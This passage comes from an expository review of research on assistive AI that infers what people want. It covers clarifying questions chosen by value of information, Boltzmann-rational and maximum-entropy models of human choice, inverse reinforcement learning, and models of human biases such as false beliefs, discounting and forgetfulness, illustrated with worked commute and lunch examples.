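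A designer could recover some of this by running reward learning in short rounds, alternating between feedback and action. The system would then need a rule for when to switch, and a good rule would have to compare the value of another answer with the value of acting now, which is the comparison an assistant POMDP is designed to make. The practical objections are stronger. The kitchens in these demonstrations are tiny, exact planning doesn't scale, and the assistant's behaviour is only as good as its model of the user.

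### Asking about intents written in language

Language models make the scaling problem worse in one respect, because nobody can list everything a user might mean by a request. Planners for assistance problems, such as AssistanceZero, don't apply directly to goals expressed in ordinary language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that handles such goals by using a language model for each step of the calculation.

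Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The model first lists up to five things the user could mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It then scores each from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation. The scores are rescaled to add up to 1 and serve as the belief about what the user means. This only roughly approximates Bayes' rule. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided using the model's own probabilities for pieces of text because these often shift with typos and length.

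Next, the model drafts five questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the belief, drafts an answer and estimates how good that answer would be. The value of asking a question is the average of these estimates over the meanings, minus a penalty for the extra words. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than that of answering now. It is also short-sighted, because it looks only one question ahead.

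The first task used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B when its first answer ended the conversation:

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
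| Same belief, seeking information for its own sake, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| ReAct (the model reasons in writing before each step) | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Same belief, seeking information for its own sake, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Model that was shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The differences in score are small, and REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions. The method that seeks only information keeps asking as long as answers narrow down the user's meaning, even when they no longer improve the reply. A majority vote over 20 ReAct attempts scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used more than three times as many tokens. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct.

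In a second version of the task, the user could correct a bad answer. This makes answering early less risky, so a sensible assistant should ask fewer questions. REVOIR asked fewer, and at six of its seven word budgets the total number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran on the same small model.

The second task, ADAPT, is a simulated household in which the assistant cooks for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it hadn't met before. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the figures for rival methods from the original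 ADAPT paper rather than rerunning the methods. They also had REVOIR ask all its questions before it began to cook, a restriction that Shah and colleagues argue against. The other methods could ask while cooking, so the restriction probably held REVOIR back.

ReAct relies entirely on the model's own reasoning to decide whether to ask a question, and more reasoning did not lead to more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores rose only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They think the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the counts. All three are among their makers' smaller models,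 so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

Asking fewer questions can also work well. With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly, covered several meanings at once, and outscored all the methods that asked questions. For the Santa question, it named actors from five different versions. This resembles the robot arm that moves towards both cups, and it works when a longer answer takes the reader little extra effort. The scoring favoured this strategy because it didn't penalise length.

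No real user took part in either task, which is the biggest weakness of the evidence. Nine people did check the simulated user by reading logged conversations, and they agreed with it on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. When they preferred one of two answers, that answer also had the higher automatic score in 41 of 57 cases, so gaps of one or two hundredths in this score between methods don't mean much.

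The simulated user also replied strictly from a written description of what it meant, which puts it close to the top row of the newsletter table. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a less helpful version that brushed off one question in five with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", and REVOIR still performed well. But an assistant can easily recognise such replies as uninformative. Confident wrong answers are harder to spot and do more damage, and this simulated user was not set up to give any.

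## What does an assistant infer when it puts human error down to chance?

People sometimes give confident wrong answers, and an assistant needs to explain why. The usual explanation is that people mostly choose what they value and otherwise err at random. Ho and Griffiths note that designers of interactive systems and econometricians commonly assume this. They also call the assumption of rationality false, because psychologists have documented systematic departures from it since the 1970s. But the assumption lets a designer use a single formula to infer preferences from behaviour.

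### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a person drives to work by road A or road B. The roads are worth V(A) and V(B) to them, but each morning they act on slightly wrong impressions, V(A) + g/β and V(B) + h/β. Here g and h are random errors, and a larger β makes them matter less. The person takes road A when its impression is the higher one, which happens when

h − g < β × (V(A) − V(B))

To turn this into a probability, the designer has to pick a distribution for the errors. The convenient choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The difference between two independent Gumbel errors falls below x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so

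P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))) = e^(βV(A)) / (e^(βV(A)) + e^(βV(B)))

More options just add terms to the bottom of the fraction, because the highest of several Gumbel-distributed impressions also has a Gumbel distribution. In longer tasks, V becomes Q(s, a | θ), the value to a person with parameters θ of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there:

P(a | s, θ) = e^(βQ(s, a | θ)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b | θ))

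This is the Boltzmann-rational model, which is called the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. Normally distributed errors would give similar probabilities but no such simple formula.

The rationality coefficient β runs from 0, where the person chooses at random, towards infinity, where they always take the best option. Unlike the flat slip rate in the cursor example, the formula makes worse mistakes rarer. With β = 1, the person takes a road that is worse by one unit 27% of the time, but one worse by five units only 0.7% of the time.

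### A small preference or a careless person

Someone who picks A 75% of the time picks it three times as often as B, so

β × (V(A) − V(B)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value the person sees between the options. The person may see a difference of one unit and have a β of 1.1, or see a difference of 11 units and have a β of 0.1. An assistant can therefore learn from clicks which option someone prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them, and it would need to know that to decide whether a question is worth the interruption.

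Researchers usually deal with this by fixing either the scale of the rewards or β. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, scale every candidate set of preference weights to length 1, so that β is comparable between them. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) instead sets the constant that plays the role of 1/β to 1, "without loss of generality". Either choice works as long as one β suits all the data. If a person steers clumsily but compares finished routes carefully, the two kinds of data need different values of β, and no rescaling of the rewards can make them equal.

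### Inferring rewards with it

In IRL, many reward functions explain the same behaviour, including one that gives zero for everything. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir respond by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from prior knowledge, and each of the person's actions updates it. As *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explains, the Boltzmann-rational model supplies the probability of each action:

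P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × …

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach an exponential formula without any story about errors. They describe each route by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and require the predicted routes to have the same average features as the observed ones. Many distributions over routes satisfy this. They pick the one with the highest entropy, since it favours no route more than the features require. Maximising entropy under these constraints gives log P(route) = θ · f(route) + constant, where f(route) lists the features and θ contains one multiplier for each. Hence

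P(route | θ) ∝ e^(θ · f(route))

The multipliers serve as reward weights, and their overall size has the same effect as β. The algorithm fits them by raising the weight of features that are more common in the observed routes than in the predicted ones, and lowering the weight of those that are less common. When actions have predictable results, the fitting problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

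Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 77.3% for one that applied the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction using the value of the best onward route.

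The junction-by-junction model can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose three such routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first stretch. The driver first chooses between two roads, so the model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips before fitting the model because they were too short, too cyclic or too noisy. This is a reasonable way to clean GPS data, but it probably also removed some of the driving that would have been hardest to explain with the model.

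This approach is still standard. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most IRL algorithms assume behaviour is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or described by a closely related maximum-entropy model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum-entropy IRL as a response to the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

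### Ten days on the long road

The most damaging assumption is that errors are independent. The Bayesian formula multiplies the probabilities of separate decisions, so yesterday's mistake makes today's no more likely. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also multiplies across every decision in every recorded demonstration, even though its method estimates what the expert believes about the world.

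Suppose an assistant that suggests routes watches a woman take the long road to work ten days in a row. It considers two hypotheses, that she prefers the long road by one unit or the short road by one unit. With β = 1, she would take the long road 73% of the time under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.7, so each trip multiplies the odds that she prefers the long road by that much.

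| Trips, all on the long road | Odds that she prefers it, β = 1 | Odds that she prefers it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ to 1 | about 22,000 to 1 |

Now suppose she wrongly believes the short road is closed. She would take the long road whichever one she preferred, so her trips are almost no evidence of her preference, but the assistant still arrives at odds of 22,000 to 1 that she prefers the long road. It can explain ten long trips by someone who prefers the short road only as ten separate slips, which have a probability of about one in 500,000. She actually made one mistake and acted on it ten times. Setting β to 0.1 only means that the assistant needs more trips to become this sure. Once it is, it has no reason to mention that the short road is open.

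### Measuring β

Many designers leave β at 1 or use whatever value works. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses β = 10 with reward weights of length 1, after trying several settings. If the two roads still differed by one unit, a single trip at β = 10 would produce the 22,000 to 1 ratio.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to measure β instead. Their simulated people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, with rewards that depended on colour. They gave feedback through demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. To calibrate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that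 β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. It worked much better than the default of 1 when people were very noisy, because 1 was then too high. Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, because the probability the model assigns to an error under the person's true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A single error can then nearly rule out that reward function. Underestimating β leaves the assistant closer to its prior, which made the inferred reward values less accurate in the simulations but the resulting behaviour hardly any worse.

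Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, who were short-sighted, paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about how things would turn out. They measured performance as regret, where 0 means the assistant does as well as if it knew the reward function and 1 means it does no better than chance. Fitting a single noise parameter, β, can compensate for much of this bias. For people who were both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, it cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, with margins of error of around 0.1, while an assistant with an exact model of both biases reached 0.05.

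Calibrating β did not help with optimism, because the best-fitting β for an optimistic person varied from one reward function to another, so a value from the calibration tasks didn't transfer well. Extremely short-sighted people did behave much as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts, but all the candidate reward functions fitted their behaviour about equally well, so the assistant couldn't tell which was right.

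Seven people then did the same kind of task. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, with a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The result was strongest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because a system that knows a person's demonstrations are clumsy can ask for comparisons instead. The advice to err on the low side when estimating β is therefore limited, since an assistant that underestimates how well people compare paths may not ask them to.

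The study is encouraging but small. Its error bars treat the 35 trials from seven people as independent, and if the significance tests do too, the p-values are too low. The participants also pursued rewards the researchers had assigned, and time pressure mostly produces slips, which a random-error model handles well.

Fitting β wouldn't correct the route assistant's mistake. If it estimated β from the commute itself, ten identical choices would push the estimate up, and the woman would look like a very careful driver who loves the long road. Calibration would do better in one respect. Suppose someone asked her to take the shorter way and she still took the long road. The fitted β would drop to zero, and the assistant would rightly learn nothing about her taste from the ten trips. But if it used the same β for all her choices, it would learn nothing from the others either.

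### When no hypothesis fits

A low β can mean that the person is careless or that they care about something the assistant cannot represent. Bobu and colleagues use it as a warning of the second case. Their robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β. If the most likely β is low for every θ, none of the preferences the robot can represent explains what the person did.

They tested this with a robot arm that carries a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent preferences about efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When participants had to keep the arm away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β on the correct hypothesis. When they had to keep it away from their own body, which the robot couldn't represent, β was low for every hypothesis.

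The warning failed when the person started from a different position, although the arm's start and end points were the same. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The method fails on the long commute for the same reason, because a false hypothesis happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the range of hypotheses grows, and think the remedy is more varied data.

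There was also a false alarm when people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, whereas the optimal path under the robot's formula drops it at once. Individual demonstrations therefore looked noisy, although the robot represented this preference and identified it from all 12 demonstrations together.

The method also works on corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. A push straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. A twist to keep the cup upright also changes its height a little, but with more effort than needed, so the robot estimates a low β and learns little from the twist.

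A study with another 12 people compared this robot with one that used a fixed β. When the robot couldn't represent what people were correcting, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they had been told to teach it, but there was no significant difference when it could. Participants noticed less unwanted learning in the robot that estimated β, but did not rate it as significantly better at understanding or completing the task.

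Those ratings make sense, because ignoring the twist preserves the robot's height setting but does nothing about the tilt. Discarding input helps when the input was an accident, or when the assistant can't represent what the person meant and would otherwise spoil settings that were already right. In the second case, though, the assistant also discards a real preference, and the person has to keep correcting the same fault. This is a serious failure if the preference is to keep hot coffee away from their clothes.

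Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask when β is low, while an assistive robot could dismiss the correction and carry on. Asking seems the better default for both when the person cares about the outcome and a question would be little trouble. They acknowledge that a robot can't tell from a low β whether a preference is missing or its model of how people choose is wrong. Five twists in the same direction are unlikely to all be accidents, but an assistant that judges and discards each one separately will miss the pattern.

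### The case for plain noise

Treating errors as chance is still often sensible. It requires only one extra number, which Ghosal and colleagues could estimate from 20 pieces of feedback in their simulations. It also keeps learning manageable on a large scale, as in the taxi model, which used a map of over 300,000 road segments. The same formula covers demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands, so an assistant can combine them.

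When errors really are independent, they also average out. Suppose the woman prefers the short road by one unit, knows that it is open, and has a β of 1. An assistant that starts with even odds will favour the wrong road about 5% of the time after 11 trips, and about 0.02% of the time after 51. The assistant doesn't need to explain the individual mistakes, because more data corrects for them. But if she wrongly believes the short road is closed, more data makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

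Richer models need more data, and someone has to decide which biases to include. Ho and Griffiths point out that psychologists have a long list of biases but often can't tell which will dominate in a new situation. They describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles, in which models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. The training data covered 90 pairs of gambles. With over 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat all the existing psychological theories. An assistant that has seen one person make a few dozen choices is much closer to the 90-pair case. However, the winning model in 2015 consisted of known human heuristics, so the result is better evidence for using few free parameters than for ignoring bias.

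## What changes when a person's errors get parameters of their own?

The woman who drove the long road ten days in a row misled the route assistant because it could explain her trips only by her liking the road or slipping ten separate times. A bias parameter adds a third explanation. Suppose the designer adds a 10% prior chance that she believes the short road is closed, in which case she takes the long one whatever she prefers. The other assumptions stay the same: even prior odds on her preference, a difference of one unit between the roads, and β = 1.

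### Ten trips again

If she prefers the long road, there are two ways to get ten long trips. Either she thinks the short road is closed, which makes them certain, or she knows it is open and picks the long road each day with probability 0.731:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.731¹⁰ ≈ 0.139

If she prefers the short road, the same sum gives

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.269¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

The odds that she prefers the long road are the ratio of the two, or about 1.4 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 without the extra parameter.

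| Trips, all on the long road | Odds that she prefers it, errors as noise | Same odds, with the belief parameter | Probability that she thinks the short road is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 100 | over 10⁴³ to 1 | 1.0 to 1 | over 0.99 |

With the belief parameter, the odds rise for three days and then fall. At β = 1, even someone who likes the long road takes the short one about one day in four, so a long unbroken run points less to a taste for the long road and more to the short road being closed. At β = 5, by contrast, someone who likes the long road hardly ever leaves it, and ten trips give odds of 9.4 to 1. But the odds can't exceed 10 to 1 at any β, because someone who prefers the short road always has at least a 10% chance of making the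 same trips.

Including a prior for false beliefs matters more than its exact value. If the designer had put the chance of a false belief at 1%, ten trips would give odds of about 5 to 1, still far below 22,000 to 1.

The two assistants now act differently. Suppose each can either book the long road for tomorrow or tell her that the short one is open. The road she prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If the assistant tells her, reading the message subtracts 0.05. She then chooses for herself, and at β = 1 she picks the road she prefers 73% of the time, so telling her is worth 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68. The assistant that treats errors as noise expects almost exactly 1 from booking the long road, so it makes the booking. The other assistant expects only 0.58 from booking, so it tells her.

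The message also makes her later trips informative again. If she takes the short road on the next three days, the odds that she prefers it become about 14 to 1.

### Lunch, temptation and a closed noodle shop

A real person may have several kinds of error at once, and the assistant doesn't know which. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and lapses of self-control together. Its simulated person walks around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The hidden parameters are how much the person values each place, which places they think are open, how noisy their choices are, and how strongly they favour rewards that are close.

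The last of these is hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. People who discount this way can change their minds as they get closer to a reward. Suppose k = 1, a vegetarian café is worth 12 and a donut shop is worth 6. The café is five steps away, and the donut shop is three steps along the same route. At the start, the café is worth 12/6 = 2 and the donuts 6/4 = 1.5, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth the full 6, while the café, two steps further on, is worth 12/3 = 4, so the person goes in and eats donuts.

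Evans and colleagues call this person naive for not foreseeing the temptation. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees it. If there is a six-step route to the café that avoids the donut shop, they take it, because it is worth 12/7 ≈ 1.7, which is more than 1.5.

Both walks look inefficient to an assistant without a discounting parameter. If there was another donut shop closer to the start, as in the original example, the naive person didn't take the shortest route to anywhere they might have wanted to go. With the parameter, the assistant can infer from that person's walk roughly how much they value the café. They set off for it, so it is worth more than 1.5 times as much to them as the donuts, but they gave in at the donut shop's door, so it is worth less than 3 times as much.

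Other explanations can fit too. In one version of the task the noodle shop is closed, and someone who takes the detour might have been heading there without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore keep a joint distribution over all the parameters. The walk suggests that the person likes noodles if they probably thought the shop was open, but has no bearing on whether they like noodles if they knew it was closed.

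In one case, the person eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because they took a detour to avoid temptation on the café trip. A model without the discounting parameter infers that they prefer donuts.

Evans and colleagues asked people to make the same judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 27 (54%) thought the person preferred the café. The researchers count this as agreement with the model, but coin tosses could easily produce the same split. The result does suggest that people don't just count choices, since most would then have said donuts.

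Their other two experiments are better evidence. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen earlier trips to the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both walks. Another 71 people, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. Temptation also ranked lower in the model, because it works only if the values fall in a narrow range. So the model's inferences about why someone chose a place to eat roughly match people's. But people can be wrong about each other, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

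### Wrong about the controls, the past or the road

The closed-road example involves a false belief about a single fact. People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Suppose someone thinks each key press moves a cursor by one centimetre, when it moves two. They want to reach a target four centimetres away, so they press four times in quick succession and overshoot to eight. An assistant that assumes they understand the controls infers a target at eight centimetres. One that knows about the mistake infers a target at four, and can halve the cursor's speed.

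Reddy, Dragan and Levine (*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, 2018) use a person's behaviour to estimate what they believe their actions will do. They first watch the person do tasks with known goals, and look for the rules of movement under which the person's actions would have made sense. They then hold those rules fixed and use them to infer the person's goals in new tasks. The assistant helps by working out where the person expected an action to take them and choosing the action that actually leads there.

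One training task isn't enough. If the person always has the same goal, the data fit a person who believes that every key leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues get around this by using several tasks, or by assuming that what the person expects is something that at least one of the available actions could really do. They note that their algorithm could in principle work without known goals, but in practice this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn. (Whether behaviour alone can ever separate the two is a question for the next section.)

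In a simulated grid world, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from people with mistaken beliefs about movement, but learned accurate ones when it used estimates of those beliefs. In a study of 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, which is some evidence that the players were wrong about the physics and not just clumsy.

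The method assumes that the person's beliefs don't change. This is reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the controls awkward, but not for a beginner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the preferences of someone still learning to act well. They model the learner either as someone whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy approaches zero over time or as someone who gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and the impossibility of any guarantee for others.

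A person can also make a mistake because they forgot something they once knew. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models someone who acts sensibly on a faulty memory. In its test, a simulated user in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of the corridor. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being lost. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps.

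The simulated users plan around their own forgetfulness, so their behaviour reveals θ. With perfect memory, they look once and go. When θ is 0.4, they stay to collect more sightings, and at 0.7 they forget on the way and go back to check. At 1.0 they guess without looking. An assistant that treated this behaviour as noise would mistake it for aimless wandering.

To estimate θ, the assistant keeps a set of guesses about its value and, for each guess, a further set about what the user currently remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and reached 0.0087 after 100. Some values took a while to tell apart. In one run where the true θ was 0.4, the assistant also treated 0.6 as plausible for some time.

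The assistant could then do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the user of what they had seen, or take a larger one to suggest a move. It learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or lower. In the middle range it gave more reminders and more suggestions, usually just before the decisive turn. At 0.9 and above it relied more on direct suggestions, because a user that forgetful would forget the reminder immediately. This policy is sensible, and an assistant couldn't arrive at it from a single noise parameter. But the users were simulated with the same memory model that the assistant used to interpret them, and θ could take only eleven values. The tiny error therefore shows that the inference works when the model is right, not how well anyone could measure a real person's memory.

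People also make mistakes by not noticing things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road. The picture C is a subset of the objects that are there, and the driver picks one with probability

P(C) ∝ e^(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is how well the driver would really do by planning as though only the objects in C existed. |C| is the number of those objects, which is included because attention is limited. H(C) contains the biases, such as a habit of overlooking ice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have that habit, while someone from North Dakota probably wouldn't.

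The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 drives. This worked well for ice and cones, but the most dangerous bias, about parked cars, was the hardest to recover. A simulated driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and also misses out on the 100 points for reaching the destination, so drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, and the bias hardly shows in their behaviour.

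Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether IRL could explain behaviour without an attention parameter. They took a driver who overlooked ice and used IRL to fit the drives with a bonus for being on ice and adjustable noise and discounting. The resulting driver was more erratic, sometimes missed the destination, and mostly crossed the first of two ice patches between the cones, whereas the original driver crossed both about equally often. Failing to notice ice is different from being attracted to it, and no bonus of this kind reproduced the original driver's behaviour. The researchers chose this scenario to make the point, so it shows that the problem exists but doesn't show how common it is.

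The next test used ten traffic scenes from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. For 215 drivers, again simulated, the method recovered three biases about how other cars were moving. This took 80 drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The method assumed that the drivers' goals were known, whereas an assistant would usually have to infer goals and biases together.

### Consistent errors without a name

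All these methods require someone to think of the bias in advance, which Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) try to avoid in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. They observe that people tend to repeat themselves, whether from bias, muscle memory or habit. The usual Boltzmann-rational model can't represent this when the rewards are known. If someone has walked route A to work for four days and route B is shorter, the model still predicts route B on the fifth.

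Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ e^(βJ(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total reward. A person is more likely to choose a policy with a higher expected reward, but they stick to whichever one they choose. Each action is then evidence about which policy they have, so the prediction for the fifth day shifts to route A.

In a simplified version of the commute, suppose the woman has only two possible policies, always taking the long road or always taking the short one, which differ by one unit in total, with β = 1. She picks the long-road policy with probability 0.73 if she prefers that road and 0.27 if she doesn't. That choice determines all ten trips, so they count as one decision, and the odds that she prefers the long road are 2.7 to 1 after ten trips, just as they were after one.

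That is much better than 22,000 to 1, and nobody had to think of closed roads. But although the assistant predicts that she will keep taking the long road, it has no explanation for why she does, so it has no reason to predict that a message about the short road would help.

A realistic task has an enormous number of possible policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the situation and a list of random numbers, where each list produces a different policy. The training rewards both high scores and variety among the policies. A second network learns to predict a person's next action from everything they have done so far.

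They tested this on recordings of real people playing Overcooked. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on a large set of human games, although it had no human data beforehand and less than three minutes of each game to adapt to the player. This is one of the stronger results in the area because it measures how well the model predicts real people's next actions.

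The results for helping are less clear. Laidlaw and Dragan trained assistants with each model of the person, treating the person's actions as part of the environment, and paired them with a simulated partner that imitated human play. The assistants trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with the ordinary one. But giving them a memory of the partner's actions made little difference, even though they were supposed to adapt to the partner. The researchers suspect that assistants with memory are harder to train. It's also possible that most of the benefit comes from practising with a wide variety of partners. The reward was known throughout, and the researchers leave inferring unknown preferences for later work.

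### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

A person's mistakes can tell an observer more about their preferences than perfectly rational choices would. From the naive walker's lunch, an observer could infer roughly how much they valued the café relative to donuts. If the walker had had perfect self-control, the observer could have inferred only which they liked more.

Noise has the same effect if its size is known. Take three people who prefer road A to road B by one, two and three units. If they are perfectly rational, they all take road A every day, and an assistant can't tell them apart. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take it 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, and with enough trips the assistant can work out how much each of them cares. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove more generally that, for any number of possible reward functions, there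 are decision problems in which a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which one is true, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it exactly.

They also tested particular biases in simulation, such as optimism and short-sightedness, by changing one part of the planning calculation at a time. The assistant knew the type and strength of the bias. In 20 small random decision problems, the assistant learned more from an irrational person than from a rational one at one or more strengths of every type of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses.

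The driving example shows why. A car has to merge into traffic, and the driver could have any of four sets of preferences, which include how much they care about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way in all four cases. A driver who plans three steps ahead and cares enough about speed tries to overtake by going off the road. The assistant gained 0.004 units of information from watching the seven-step driver, which is practically none, and 0.696 from watching the three-step driver, which is about enough to rule out half the possibilities.

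This finding is limited because Chan and colleagues compared perfect rationality with the best strength of each bias, and an assistant can't choose how biased its users are. Many strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The benefit also requires a precise model of the bias. An assistant that mistakes the bias for random noise can end up worse off than if it had learned nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they haven't tested this in a user study.

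### Advice to people who may not take it

The commuter's assistant fixed the problem by telling her something. Advice suits an assistant that models biases because it leaves the person in charge, but the assistant then has to understand why people turn advice down.

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the simulated user first thinks of an action and then considers the assistant's suggestion. The user makes a Boltzmann-rational choice between the two, based on a perception of their values that may be biased. The assistant jointly infers the bias and the user's tastes from how the user responds to each suggestion.

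One task was planning a day out from 100 possible sights. About half the simulated users had an anchoring bias and wouldn't consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose such a user turns down a museum 800 metres away. An assistant without a bias parameter takes this as a sign that they don't like museums. An assistant with one can infer that the museum may be too far away, and might suggest a closer sight that would bring the route within 500 metres of it.

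Over 75 runs, the version that inferred the bias did significantly better after 11 interactions than versions that assumed either that everyone had it or that no one did. This comparison isolates the benefit of the parameter, as many studies in the area fail to do. The assistant outperformed systems that learned the user's tastes and then took over the planning, but only from 18 interactions onward. It was slower at first because it could change the plan only through the user.

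The second task was managing stock for a shop that sells three products. Users planned for the average demand plus θ standard deviations, where a positive θ means optimism. If average demand is 6 with a standard deviation of 2, a user with θ = 1 plans for a demand of 8.

| Who decides | Average reward over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| User alone | 123.7 |
| User at first, then the system, using what it has inferred | 165.6 |
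| User with advice | 185.5 |
| System that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

The assistant that gave advice did almost as well as the system that knew exactly what the user wanted. Inferring the user's bias again worked better than assuming a fixed one. But the simulated users responded to advice according to the assistant's own model, and the study didn't test what happens when that model is wrong.

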